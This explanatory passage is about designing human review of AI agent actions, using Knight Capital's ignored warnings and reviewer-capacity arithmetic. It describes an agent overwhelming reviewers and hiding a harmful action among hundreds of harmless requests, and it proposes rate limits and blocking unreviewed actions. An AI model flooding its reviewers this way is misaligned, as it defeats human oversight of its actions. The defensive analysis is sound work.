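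A delay also achieves nothing unless someone uses it. At Knight Capital, the first warning e-mail went out almost an hour and a half before the market opened, but nobody acted on the messages. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable system could overwhelm human reviewers with requests. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each can handle 96 in an eight-hour day, so an agent that submits 1,000 in that time would leave more than 900 unchecked. The delay therefore needs a rate limit on requests, and the company has to decide what happens to an action nobody has reviewed in time. If it goes ahead automatically, the agent can get a harmful action through by burying it among hundreds of harmless ones. If it stays blocked, a flood of requests only holds up the agent's own work.
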